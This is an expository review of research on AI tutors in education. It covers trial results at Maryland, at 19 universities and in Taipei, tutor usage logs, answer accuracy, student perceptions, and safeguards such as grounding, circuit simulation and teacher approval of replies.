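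The pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P, a critic of AI in schools, reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026) that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant. One possible reason is that an official chatbot on the course page makes AI seem permitted, so students use ChatGPT for work they would otherwise have done themselves. Testing this would require a record of students' ChatGPT use, which the assistant's own logs don't include.

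Differences between the two groups of instructors could also explain the result. An instructor who sets 20 quizzes on the course platform will have far more recorded student participation than one who sets five on paper, with or without AI. With only 15 instructors in each group, random assignment may not have evened out such differences.

The result is poor evidence that being tutored by an AI lowers grades, because so little tutoring took place. Bartanen argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings, since a tool that hardly anyone uses should have hardly any effect. That goes a little too far, because the trial tested access, and access can affect students who never open the chatbot.

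### Instructors' own designs at 19 universities

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors decide what AI should do in their courses. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 42 instructors and 7,200 students in 55 classes (a class is one instructor teaching one course). Most of the universities are in the United States.

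The classes covered applied STEM subjects such as statistics, machine learning, optimisation and forecasting, often for business use. Some students wrote Python, but the published list of subjects does not include circuits, thermodynamics or introductory programming.

Before random assignment, every instructor had to propose a design and explain how it might help. A homework assistant with the course's own materials would qualify, but just letting students use ChatGPT for homework would not. The researchers grouped classes by subject and level, usually in twos and threes, and randomly chose which classes in each group would introduce their designs at once and which would wait a term. All instructors received the same training and technical support, so the trial did not compare keen instructors with reluctant ones.

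The designs in 30 classes had these purposes, with an average of three per class:

| Purpose | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the course | 25 | an assistant that explains concepts from the course materials |
| Guiding students with questions | 19 | a Python lab partner that explains errors but doesn't write graded code |
| Practice and exam preparation | 18 | a generator that puts tested concepts into new scenarios |
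| Role-play | 8 | a factory owner with a business problem |
| Simulation | 8 | a negotiation game between AI agents, some built by students |
| Reflection and relevance | 6 | a coach whose suggestions about a chart students accept, change or reject |
| Learning about AI | 5 | a search for errors in the AI's work |

Some of these designs reverse the usual roles of tutor and student. In one role-play, the AI plays a business owner who wants the business to run better but doesn't know the profit on each product. Students have to ask about revenues and costs, work out the profits and decide what to maximise. The AI doesn't give them the answer if they paste in the question.

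Other designs caused more problems. One instructor dropped a case-study chatbot because it kept answering the discussion questions, even after the instructor had rewritten its prompt several times. Another had to add a rule in about week five to stop the AI from giving away quiz answers. In 13 of 25 interviews, instructors said that use was uneven or depended on the circumstances. One found that students ignored the tools unless they earned points for using them.

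### Comparing changes instead of scores

Exams in different courses are not equally hard, so a direct comparison of scores would mean little. Li, Bray and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Suppose two statistics classes have these average exam scores:

| | Last year, without AI | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class that introduced AI | 68 | 74 | +6 |
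| Class that did not | 75 | 77 | +2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +4 |

The class that used AI improved by 6 points from last year, to 74. The class without AI improved by 2 points, to 77, perhaps because this year's students were stronger. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives an estimated AI effect of 4 points, or 0.32 SD if the standard deviation is 12.5 points. Comparing only this year's scores would suggest that AI did harm, while looking only at the first class's improvement would attribute all 6 points to AI.

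The trial's main regression applies the same idea to many classes and terms. In simplified form, it is:

score = class average + term effect + β × AI + other differences

Here AI is 1 in the term when a class introduces its design and 0 in terms without one. The class average absorbs lasting differences between courses and instructors, the term effect absorbs changes that all classes share, and β is the effect of AI. A separate variable covers later terms with the same design, but only three class-terms contributed to it, so the trial can't show whether the gains last. (A class-term is one class in one term.)

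The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If the instructor in the example had also written an easier exam that added 3 points, the true effect of AI would be 1 point instead of 4. This is a concern because instructors knew when their own classes were using AI, and many of them are authors of the paper. However, the instructors had to choose the exam measure before they knew their group.

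The gain was 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when the researchers analysed individual students and 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) when they analysed class averages. An effect of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, but the data are also consistent with an effect close to zero.

The smaller figure, which comes from the class averages, is probably more reliable because those averages include everyone. The analysis of individual students leaves out those in AI classes who refused to share their data, but not their counterparts in classes without AI. If weaker students refused more often, this would make the AI classes look better than they were.

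All the scores came from proctored, in-person exams, mostly on paper, so they measure unassisted performance. This sets the trial apart from most of the classroom studies of programming hints.

Engagement and satisfaction did not clearly change:

| Outcome | Students analysed individually | Class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 SD (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 SD (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 SD (−0.29 to 0.10) |

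Each class measured engagement in its own way, such as by attendance, homework completion or activity on the course platform. The universities' ordinary course evaluations measured satisfaction. In a separate survey, students were 16 times as likely to say the AI had improved their experience as to say it had made it worse, but only 41% of students in the AI classes responded. The course evaluations did not show that students in those classes liked their courses more.

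### Why the two university trials disagree

Experiments on AI in education often conflict. Deming, in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), reviewed 75 studies and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. The split was similar among the 14 studies that had definitely registered their plans in advance, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the positive majority. But a count can't settle a conflict between two trials that differ in so many ways:

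| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| AI | one assistant, usually in its default mode | instructors' own designs |
| Subjects | many, including humanities | applied STEM |
| Random assignment | 30 instructors | 50 classes |
| Main measure | final grade | proctored exam |
| Effect on that measure | −0.37 SD (same course), −0.29 SD (all courses) | +0.32 SD (students), +0.26 SD (classes) |

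**Chance.** Both trials have thousands of students but only a few dozen randomised units (instructors or classes). Suppose instructors' average grades vary with an SD of 0.4, on a scale where students' grades have an SD of 1. Two random groups of 15 instructors would then differ, 95% of the time and without any AI, by anything up to:

1.96 × 0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.29

That matches Maryland's overall estimate. The published P-value for that estimate implies chance variation about as large or slightly larger, so chance alone could explain the Maryland result.

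Chance is less likely to account for the whole conflict. The estimates of −0.29 and +0.26 are 0.55 SD apart, which is 2.5 to 2.9 times the standard error that the published figures imply. If both trials were measuring the same effect, a gap this large would occur in about one in a hundred pairs of trials, or less often. With so few units, though, the standard errors are uncertain.

Some of Maryland's fall in grades may reflect students skipping work rather than learning less, because a final grade usually includes homework and participation as well as exams. If homework counts for 30% of the grade, a student who skips two of ten assignments can lose 6 points out of 100 and still know just as much. Analysing exam marks from the same sections separately would test this.

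Marks for unsupervised work can also be too high. Deming describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm despite a ban on AI, but 49% on a proctored final. If Maryland's students used AI for their homework, that should have made the sections with the assistant look better, not worse.

The trials found conflicting effects on engagement, which the choice between grades and exams can't explain. Engagement fell by 0.37 to 0.90 SD at Maryland, while the intervals from the 19 universities exclude any fall larger than 0.35 SD. The comparison is rough because those intervals describe an average over many different measures, but something other than the exams must also differ between the trials.

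**Exclusions.** Li, Bray and colleagues left out 23 of 67 class-terms from the exam analysis, which is about a third of both the class-terms and the students:

| Reason | Class-terms | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Exam was not secure against AI | 10 | 869 |
| Major change to the curriculum or assessment | 6 | 972 |
| Change of instructor | 4 | 383 |
| AI design hardly used or never introduced | 2 | 186 |
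| Mistake in the random assignment | 1 | 22 |

The researchers planned most of these exclusions in advance, but not the rule about secure exams. The rule makes sense because exams taken with AI would measure assisted performance, but it removed ten class-terms after assignment. If it removed more weak results from the AI group than from the comparison group, the estimated gain is too large.

This can be partly tested with the data. The results were similar when the researchers put back the two classes that had failed to introduce their designs properly. None of the paper's 12 alternative estimates includes the ten classes with insecure exams. Adding them would show how much the result depends on the exclusion rule.

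Maryland could estimate the effect in its STEM courses alone, but splitting 30 instructors by subject would leave very few in each group. A better test would compare the one or two courses where many students used the assistant with those where almost nobody did. If grades fell just as much where almost nobody used it, the assistant's answers were not the cause. If grades fell only where students used it, Bartanen's objection would be much weaker.

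**Design and instructor involvement.** Li, Bray and colleagues think the main reason is that instructors know their students and can build tools for the problems they see in their classes. They also note that most of their instructors made students try a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Maryland's assistant usually answered straight away. This explanation fits the short experiments in which a hint-giving chatbot avoided most of the harm an open one caused.

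Neither trial can test it, however, because the 19-university trial had no group with a standard assistant and the Maryland trial had no group with instructors' own designs. The contrast between the trials is also less sharp than it sounds, because Maryland's instructors could choose the materials and the mode, though few changed the default. The researchers say the 19-university trial is too small to compare designs, so it can't show which ones worked.

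Even the gain at the 19 universities may not be due to AI alone. An instructor who builds a practice-exam generator also gives students more practice and thinks harder about what the exam requires. A booklet of extra problems might have produced part of the gain. To separate these explanations, a trial would need to assign similar instructors to use a standard assistant, design their own, or spend the same amount of time preparing without AI.

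In both trials, students without the tools could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the results show the effect of adding a university's own AI to whatever students already use, rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI. The 19-university trial deserves more weight as evidence about learning because it used secure exams and compared each class with its own past. Maryland's trial is more useful as a warning that switching on a course chatbot with default settings may achieve very little.

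### The order of practice problems in Taipei

A trial that assigns individual students at random has many more independent units. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran such a trial in a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools in Taipei, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort.

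The two groups differed only in the order of their practice problems. One group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard in each module. For the other, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

The algorithm estimates how well a student started, how fast the student is learning and how good the student could become. It begins with many guesses about these three quantities and gives more weight to those that match what the student does. A language model supplies some of the evidence by judging how many attempts were serious and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that should lead to the best performance, and gives the student the first problem in that sequence. After the student solves it, the process repeats.

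Suppose a student solves a medium problem on loops in two serious attempts and asks the chatbot one sensible question. The algorithm will probably raise its estimate and may set a hard problem next. If another student needs eight attempts and keeps asking for the answer, another medium problem may be a better choice. In the fixed sequence, both students would get the same next problem.

At the end of the course, students took a written exam without devices, and external graders marked it. The group with adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, but this estimate depends on how much they assume students learn in a year. The gain could be as much as a full year under another benchmark they cite.

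The trial tests the effect of sequencing. Both groups had the chatbot, so the 0.15 SD difference between them does not show whether having it raised or lowered scores overall.

Beginners gained 0.22 SD from the adaptive order, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students, mainly because it excludes those who dropped out or whom the organisers flagged for cheating. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

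Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order used the chatbot more productively, asking for explanations more often and for answers less often. A statistical analysis linked almost all of the exam gain to more time and more attempts on the platform. Chung and colleagues caution that this does not prove the extra effort caused the gain, because they did not assign effort at random.

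## What students report and what usage records show

Most universities that introduce an AI tutor don't run a trial. They have the tutor's logs and perhaps a student survey, but no similar group of students working without the tutor. Logs are good evidence of when, how often and for what students use the tutor. If the course can link the logs to student records, they are also good evidence of which students use it. But universities can't tell from them what those students would have learned without the tutor.

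### Who uses the tutors, and when

CodeAid was one of the first AI tutors to run for a whole term in a large course. Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) offered it to about 700 students in a 12-week C programming course at the University of Toronto. The tutor answered questions, explained code and suggested fixes, but it outlined a program's steps instead of giving working code.

Harvard's introductory computer science course, CS50, brought in its own chatbot, the CS50 Duck, in summer 2023. *Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, reports that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 with instructions to guide students towards a solution. Each student started with ten "hearts", used one per message and regained one every three minutes. This limit kept costs down and encouraged students to think before asking.

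The Georgia Tech team behind the circuit tutor has published the most complete usage records from engineering courses. *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education* covers a newer version that draws on course materials and ran in two courses in autumn 2025.

| Tutor and course | Students in the course | Students who used it | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAid, C programming | about 700 | 372 | 23 questions per user |
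| Georgia Tech tutor, circuit analysis | 113 | 72 | 220 exchanges per user |
| Georgia Tech tutor, signal processing | 166 (50 places on the tutor) | 44 | 260 exchanges per user |
| CS50 Duck, autumn 2023 | about 500 | 97% of survey respondents | 78% of respondents used it "frequently" or "constantly" |

Usage varied widely. Just over half of the CodeAid users who shared their data asked fewer than ten questions all term, while one asked 333. Women asked 34 questions on average and men 18. Some students liked being able to ask many questions without a person judging them, but the study did not test whether this explains the difference between women and men.

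Students mostly used the tutors just before work was due. In the signal processing course, more than 70% of questions came in the last two days before a homework deadline, and use fell almost to zero right after it. The number of active users also declined after the first three weeks in both Georgia Tech courses, so a university that judged demand by the first two weeks would overestimate it.

About 36% of the CodeAid requests that the researchers classified were questions about programming, 32% were for help with debugging, and 24% were for help writing code. Students rarely ask for comments on finished work unless the tutor is designed mainly to give them. At Maryland, fewer than 1% of requests were for such comments.

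Records of what students ask a tutor can help an instructor decide what to explain again in the next class. In spring 2025, 51 of the 53 students in a circuit analysis class registered for the first version of the Georgia Tech tutor. Chen and colleagues found that one homework problem drew many questions before and after students submitted their solutions. Students often asked about the passive sign convention, the rule for deciding whether a component absorbs or supplies power.

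Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026) propose the same use for Stan, their thermodynamics assistant at the University of Delaware. Stan matches a student's question to the textbook's index and the lecture transcripts, then answers with chapter and page references. It runs a small open model on the department's own computers, so students' questions never go to an outside company. The paper focuses on Stan's design and technical failures, so it does not show that students found the assistant useful.

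A tutor's logs also don't record students' use of other tools. The Toronto course banned ChatGPT, but 57% of the 200 students who answered an anonymous survey said they had used it, compared with 61% for CodeAid. Ninety students had used ChatGPT at least "sometimes", compared with 66 for CodeAid. Students liked that ChatGPT accepted longer questions and wrote example code, which CodeAid was designed not to provide.

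### How often the answers were right

Kazemitabaar and colleagues checked 1,749 of CodeAid's responses by hand and found 79% correct, counting even a minor inaccuracy as incorrect. Students had to rate each response from 1 to 5 before they could ask another question, so the ratings cover everyone who kept using the tool:

| Feature | Correct responses | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explain code | 95% | 4.17 |
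| Help write code | 92% | 3.29 |
| General question | 91% | 4.04 |
| Question about the student's code | 66% | 3.28 |
| Help fix code | 63% | 2.67 |

CodeAid was least accurate at finding what was wrong with a student's own program, which is where beginners most need help. Students' ratings partly followed accuracy. However, students gave low ratings to its help with writing code even though that help was usually correct, perhaps because many wanted code and got an outline.

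Accuracy rose from 74% to 87% after a mid-term update that included a newer model, GPT-3.5. Some of the improvement came from students asking for fixes less often and asking general questions more often. This shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about six points if each feature had stayed at its average accuracy.

A senior member of CS50's staff checked the 64 answers that the Duck posted on the course forum in summer 2023. It correctly answered 22 of 25 questions about course content and 30 of 39 about administration. With only 25 answers, the true rate for course content could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. In the autumn, staff endorsed 70 of its 180 forum answers, but an answer without an endorsement isn't necessarily wrong. Liu, Zenke and colleagues suspect that students were by then asking the Duck directly and taking only the harder questions to the forum.

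In the Georgia Tech study, an evaluator read 260 exchanges and found factual errors in 5.8% of them. At that rate, the average user's 235 exchanges would include about 14 with a factual error. The tutor also misjudged a student's answer in 14 of the 260 exchanges (5.4%). That percentage understates the risk to a student who wants an answer checked, because many exchanges contained no answer to judge. If all 14 mistakes occurred in the 82 exchanges where students submitted a solution for feedback, the tutor would have misjudged 17% of those.

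### An accuracy score of 98.9%

Wlodarski (2026), in *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness*, reports a much higher figure for a software-engineering tutor. In autumn 2024, 29 master's students at Carnegie Mellon's Silicon Valley campus used a customised version of GPT-3.5 to learn about cryptocurrency trading and a method of software design. The course instructor scored 60 of its answers from 0 to 3 for accuracy. Fifty-eight got full marks and two got 2:

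(58 × 3 + 2 × 2) / (60 × 3) = 178 / 180 ≈ 98.9%

The 98.9% figure is an average score, and 96.7% of the answers had no fault. If the 60 answers were a random sample of everything students might ask, the true share with a fault could be between about 1% and 11%. Even if none of the 60 answers had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 5%.

But the 60 answers cover only six questions, because every student pasted in the same prompts. The instructor had written these prompts and adjusted the tutor before term until its answers were consistently acceptable. The analysis left out the follow-up questions that students wrote themselves. The result therefore supports only the claim that an instructor can prepare a tutor to answer a few known questions reliably. CodeAid ran on the same family of models in the second half of its term and answered 87% of students'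 own questions correctly, although the subjects and marking rules differed.

Relying on one main rater adds a further risk, because a wrong answer still gets full marks if the instructor overlooks the error or has the same misconception. Two teaching assistants separately rated 15 of the transcripts and agreed closely with the instructor, which makes careless or eccentric marking unlikely. But both had taken the course, so they could have missed the same errors. Wlodarski likewise says that the ratings are specific to this course and do not measure learning.

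### Students' accounts of AI errors

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi to describe errors they had seen. The students wrote about language models in general, not a particular tutor. Nearly a quarter of their comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented references. Others described convincing answers that turned out to be false, such as code for an Arduino circuit board that looked right but didn't work.

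Some students could not get the model to abandon a mistake. One said they tried a suggested fix, told the model it had failed, and were led back to the first suggestion. Another noticed the opposite problem, where the model adopted a student's wrong solution instead of correcting it. In both cases, asking again doesn't help the student find out which answer is correct.

In slightly more than half of the comments about spotting errors, students said they relied on impressions, such as an answer seeming illogical or too general. In the rest, they described checking the answer, usually against lecture slides, the textbook or a test run of the code. But 30% of the comments about checking involved going back to the same model, for example to ask how confident it was, which is a poor test because a model can sound confident when it is wrong.

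Students may also trust a tutor because of who provides it. One student trusted CodeAid more than Google because it was part of the course. In CS50, 69% of students were "very" or "generally" confident in the AI tools' accuracy, even though the course had told them not to assume the answers were right.

The list of errors is probably unrepresentative. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that students can easily check whether a reference exists, while flawed reasoning takes expertise to detect. Students may therefore notice invented references most often even if models make other errors more frequently.

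Engineering students at San Francisco State University, a public university focused on undergraduate teaching, described similar problems with general chatbots. *Meeting Students' Needs for Responsible AI* (Qin, Trainor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 65 students and interviews with 13. Half of the survey respondents called AI tools effective and another 20% called them very effective, but the interviews were less favourable. A first-year student said that having to check every confident answer made the chatbot no better than Google. Others complained that chatbots rounded too early, skipped steps and used different methods from the lecturer's.

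These students wanted a tutor that used only their course's materials, had their instructor's approval and gave hints before answers. Such preferences are useful to designers but don't reliably predict what students will do, since many Toronto students had a tutor much like this and also used ChatGPT. Limiting a tutor to course materials may not solve every problem either. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), computing students praised AI feedback as clear and specific, but one complained that it sometimes missed what their code was meant to do.

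### Why satisfaction is weak evidence of learning

The first circuit tutor prompted students after each problem to say whether its feedback was useful. Chen and colleagues collected 66 responses in the first homework week, and 60 (90.9%) rated the feedback useful. In four others, students said they already knew what the feedback contained. One response reported errors, and the last, filed under "Other", was the complaint mentioned earlier about a correct answer marked wrong.

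Students can't report errors they don't notice, so the share of faulty feedback could be higher than the 3% suggested by two complaints in 66 responses. If the circuit students reported only about 15% of errors, as learners using the faulty statistics chatbot did, two complaints would correspond to about 13 faulty pieces of feedback, or a fifth of the total. The two settings are too different for this to be a real estimate, but it shows why a low number of complaints is weak evidence that feedback is accurate.

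Some errors are almost impossible for students to notice. When Furst and Venkateshwaran first transcribed the thermodynamics lectures, the speech-recognition software wrote "fugacity", a central term in the course, as "GASB". A student searching that transcript for "fugacity" would have found nothing and might have concluded that the lecturer never mentioned it. The researchers fixed this by giving the software a list of technical terms.

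Students can also be satisfied with a tutor because it makes the work easier. A student who spends two hours finding a bug may feel stuck for most of that time, while one who gets the fix in five minutes feels the session went well. But the first student may remember more later, as the students without ChatGPT did in the C programming experiment.

A course should look beyond its ratings of AI tools, because students who are happy to receive code have little reason to complain about it. In the middle of autumn 2023, 94% of students in CS50 rated its AI tools at least "somewhat helpful". Liu, Zhao and colleagues later analysed about 10 million messages from some 211,000 users, most of them online, in *Improving AI in CS50*. The Duck had instructions not to give students direct code solutions, but 22% of its replies and 48% of its conversations contained blocks of code. Not every block was a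 solution, but the researchers found that students could often turn the Duck's examples into one with minor changes.

Code appeared in 44% of conversations with GPT-4 and 56% with GPT-4o, so replacing the model can change how a tutor teaches even when its instructions stay the same.

Higher confidence is also hard to interpret. Wlodarski's students became more confident that they could use AI to learn about an unfamiliar field. But their confidence in designing software models grew most, and that question did not mention AI. Their lectures and project work probably explain much of that gain.

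Students who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. At the end of the autumn term, 73% of CS50 students had responded, and 86% of them "liked" or "loved" the tools. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 63%, if no non-respondents liked the tools, to 90%, if all of them did. The survey was not anonymous, which may have discouraged criticism. At San Francisco State, the published percentages for the questions about over-reliance and academic dishonesty fit 46 answers, so about 19 of the 65 respondents seem to have skipped them.

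Comparing grades does not establish whether a tutor helps when students choose how much to use it. In the Georgia Tech circuit course, students who used the tutor on at least nine of the 11 homework assignments averaged 95.6% in the course, while non-users averaged 92.3%. Only 16 students used it that often, and the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 8 points. Grouping students by the number of problems they worked on with the tutor gives a larger gap of 4.5 points, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

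The researchers accept that motivated students may use the tutor more. They also suggest that heavy use might protect students from failing, because almost none of the heaviest users got very low grades. A simpler explanation is that the frequent group leaves out most of the students who gave up, since a student who stops doing homework in week five can't use the tutor on nine assignments.

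## Safeguards built into the tutor and the course

No single safeguard prevents every problem with an AI tutor. Checking replies before students see them reduces errors, but even a tutor that makes no mistakes can do students' homework for them. If a tutor withholds answers, students may get them from a general chatbot instead.

### Grounding the tutor in the course

Course grounding is mainly meant to prevent advice that is reasonable in general but wrong for a particular course. Students at Aalto complained about such hints, but Mihaylova and colleagues did not test whether grounding would prevent them.

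Grounding helps less with faulty reasoning. GPT-4 made mistakes on the Munich statistics exam even though it had the solutions, and the Georgia Tech tutor made mistakes even though it drew on course materials. Neither study tested its system without these materials, so it is unclear how many errors grounding prevented.

These safeguards mostly take instructors' time. Slides already exist, but a tutor that checks homework also needs a full reference solution for each problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) call writing these solutions labour-intensive in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, and say it limits the spread of such tutors to other problems and subjects. They built an automatic solver to produce the solutions instead.

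### Running the code or simulating the circuit

Software can check some of what a model writes before a student sees it. For example, a test case is useful only if the reference solution passes it and the student's program fails it. Running both programs is quick and would have filtered out the third of PROGFEED's test cases that were invalid. But Heickal and Lan found little benefit even from valid test cases, so the check would mainly keep invalid ones from misleading students.

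A hint in ordinary language can't be tested by running it, so Phung and colleagues checked whether each hint helped GPT-3.5, acting as a simulated student, repair the program. When they used GPT-4 as the student instead, the check let through more bad hints, because GPT-4 often repaired the program even when the explanation was wrong. The method therefore works only if the simulated student is weak enough to need the help, and even cheap models may now be too good at beginners' exercises. The check also leaves some students without a hint.

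Another option is to give the model better evidence. The review *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that hints improved when the prompt included failing tests and a repaired program.

A circuit simulator can do some of the checking. Chen, Sun and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro write an ordinary worked solution and describe the circuit in a file for the simulator ngspice. If the simulator's result agrees with the worked solution, the system accepts the solution. If they differ, it repeats both steps, and a person examines any mismatch that remains. When a problem asks for a component's value instead of a voltage or current, the system puts Gemini's value into the circuit and checks that the simulator returns the voltages stated in the problem.

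| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the full system |
|---|---|---|
| 83 from a circuit textbook | 79.5% correct | 97.6% correct |
| 66 of these, with hand-drawn diagrams (four versions) | 61% to 71% | 89% to 92% |
| 43 from a different textbook | 58% | 84% |

The simulator catches mistakes in Gemini's working but not in its reading of the diagram. The earlier circuit has a 15-volt battery and resistors of 4 and 2 ohms. If Gemini makes an arithmetic error and gets 2.4 A, the simulator's answer of 2.5 A exposes it. If Gemini misreads the 4 as 40, it also writes 40 in the simulator's file, so both answers come out at 0.36 A and the system accepts a wrong solution.

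To reduce such misreadings, the system crops each voltage and current source from the diagram and has Gemini reread its direction from the cropped image. Most of the remaining failures come from misread diagrams, which also misled Sketch2Feedback's rule checker. The simulator couldn't check 17 of the 83 problems, such as those whose answer is a formula, but Gemini solved all 17 without that check.

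A correct solution is only part of good feedback. *CircuTutor* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for basic circuits that bases its explanations on a simulator's results. These results can establish that a bulb gets dimmer, but not why a student expected it to get brighter. Three experts in physics education rated 24 examples of the tutor's feedback on wrong answers. For correct physics, 93% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 74% for diagnosing the student's misconception and 43% for whether the follow-up exercise addressed it.

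### Instructor review with ValiAssist

An instructor who rewrites one AI comment often wants the same change in many others. ValiAssist, which Tang and colleagues built for programming courses, tries to infer a general rule from the edit. For example, if an instructor adds an invitation to office hours to the feedback on a badly broken program, the system might propose adding one whenever the code has severe issues and the feedback doesn't already include it. The instructor can correct the rule, apply it to the rest of the class and see which words in each submission triggered it.

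Sixteen people with programming and teaching experience tried ValiAssist and a simpler tool in which they stated their rules for feedback in ordinary language. On average, the feedback they approved met 91% of their rules with ValiAssist and 57% with the simpler tool. They also had to repair rules that the researchers had made faulty. The repaired rules gave the right result in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the simpler tool. One participant wrote five rules in the simpler tool, never looked at them again and kept accepting feedback that broke most of them.

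ValiAssist did not clearly save time. In ten minutes, participants approved about nine of 35 messages with ValiAssist and about eight without it. At that pace, 300 messages would take more than five hours, and students would no longer get their feedback within seconds. An instructor could apply ValiAssist's rules without reviewing the messages, but in a separate test on 240 cases, the rules caught only 69% of the messages that needed changing.

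The 91% also measures agreement with the instructor's wishes, not accuracy. In an earlier study with 12 participants, a third of the rules required shorter feedback and a quarter banned complete solutions. None of the ten categories of rule dealt with whether the reported fault existed. ValiAssist is therefore a more promising safeguard against poor teaching than against invented faults. No students received the feedback, so its effect on learning is unknown.

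### A person approving every message

In the strictest form of review, a person checks every reply before the student sees it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested this in mathematics lessons with pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted replies on Eedi's learning platform, and seventeen qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced each draft.

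The teachers approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no edits or with changes to only one or two characters, usually an emoji. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. They looked for errors only among the 926 drafts the teachers had changed, so the count leaves out any error a teacher overlooked.

LearnLM's task was also easier than tutoring in an engineering course, because the questions were multiple-choice and the prompt explained the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer. A student who uploads a page of circuit equations gives the model much less information about the mistake.

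Most of the edits changed the pace or tone of the conversation and had little to do with accuracy. About 44% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience, and another 20% or so changed the tone. If the same happened at a university, staff would spend more time judging when to stop questioning a student than correcting facts.

Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with the supervised AI, 60.7% after a session with a teacher alone and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. The supervised AI's advantage over teachers alone could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. No pupils received LearnLM's drafts unchecked, so the trial can't show how much the teachers' approval contributed.

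Approval also requires someone to be available whenever students ask. Fourteen of the 17 teachers named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, but the trial did not properly measure how much time it saved. School lessons have fixed hours, whereas university students often ask for help the night before a deadline, when a course would need several people on duty to approve replies.

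### Helping students notice errors

If some errors will reach students anyway, designers can try to make them easier to spot. In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction, Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with learners in a STEM subject. One was to shorten the chatbot's replies, and the other was to have it express uncertainty in every reply.

In one quasi-experimental study, shorter chatbot replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but learners did not consult other sources more often. When the chatbot always sounded uncertain, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because the study was quasi-experimental, differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

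One likely problem is that students can't tell which replies to check when the chatbot expresses doubt about all of them. If 7 of 100 replies are wrong and all 100 carry the same warning, a student who takes the warning seriously will also distrust the 93 correct replies. Li and colleagues recommend making the expressions of doubt more credible and keeping learners engaged if they stop using the chatbot. A programming tutor could, for example, express doubt only when its suggested code fails a test. That should be more useful than a standard disclaimer, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

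A general warning that an AI tutor can make mistakes is very easy to add. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave hints on simultaneous equations. Some pupils saw a message that the fox could make mistakes, so they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message that only asked them to read carefully.

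Pupils who saw the warning about mistakes asked for about 45% more hints per step. Their error rate and time per step did not clearly change. The study has no results on learning because class cancellations caused many pupils to miss the final test.

This is weak evidence for using warnings. The fox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors, so pupils had no mistakes to detect. Asking the same tutor for more hints is also different from checking its advice. If a tutor does make mistakes, a warning that leads students to ask for more hints could expose them to more errors.

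A different problem is that beginners lack the knowledge to check the chatbot's answers, which holding it back until students know the basics addresses. The results from the faulty statistics chatbot make this approach reasonable, but that experiment did not compare early and late access.

Delaying access to the tutor has a clear drawback, because beginners ask for help most and a large course may have few staff to answer them. As a compromise, a course could give beginners only hints that software has checked and open the full chatbot for revision. More generally, Li (2025), in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, recommends assessing a system's impact before a course deploys it.

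### Attempts first and graded hints

A tutor can require students to try a problem before it helps. CircuTutor lets students change the voltages and switches in a simulated circuit, but hides the bulbs' power, the correct answer and all explanations until they submit an answer. Luo and colleagues randomly assigned 30 students to use either CircuTutor or an ordinary simulator with a handout of written explanations. On an immediate test, the CircuTutor group scored 74%, compared with 59% for the other group, a significant difference after adjusting for scores on an earlier test.

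On new circuits, the CircuTutor group scored 72% and the other group 75%, so there was no sign of a gain. The paper's conclusion reports one, but its table does not support this. The main result is also hard to interpret because the comparison group's average fell from 73% before the lesson to 59% after it, which accounts for more than half of the difference in improvement between the groups. CircuTutor combined the attempt rule with animations, diagnosis and extra exercises, so the study can't isolate the effect of trying first.

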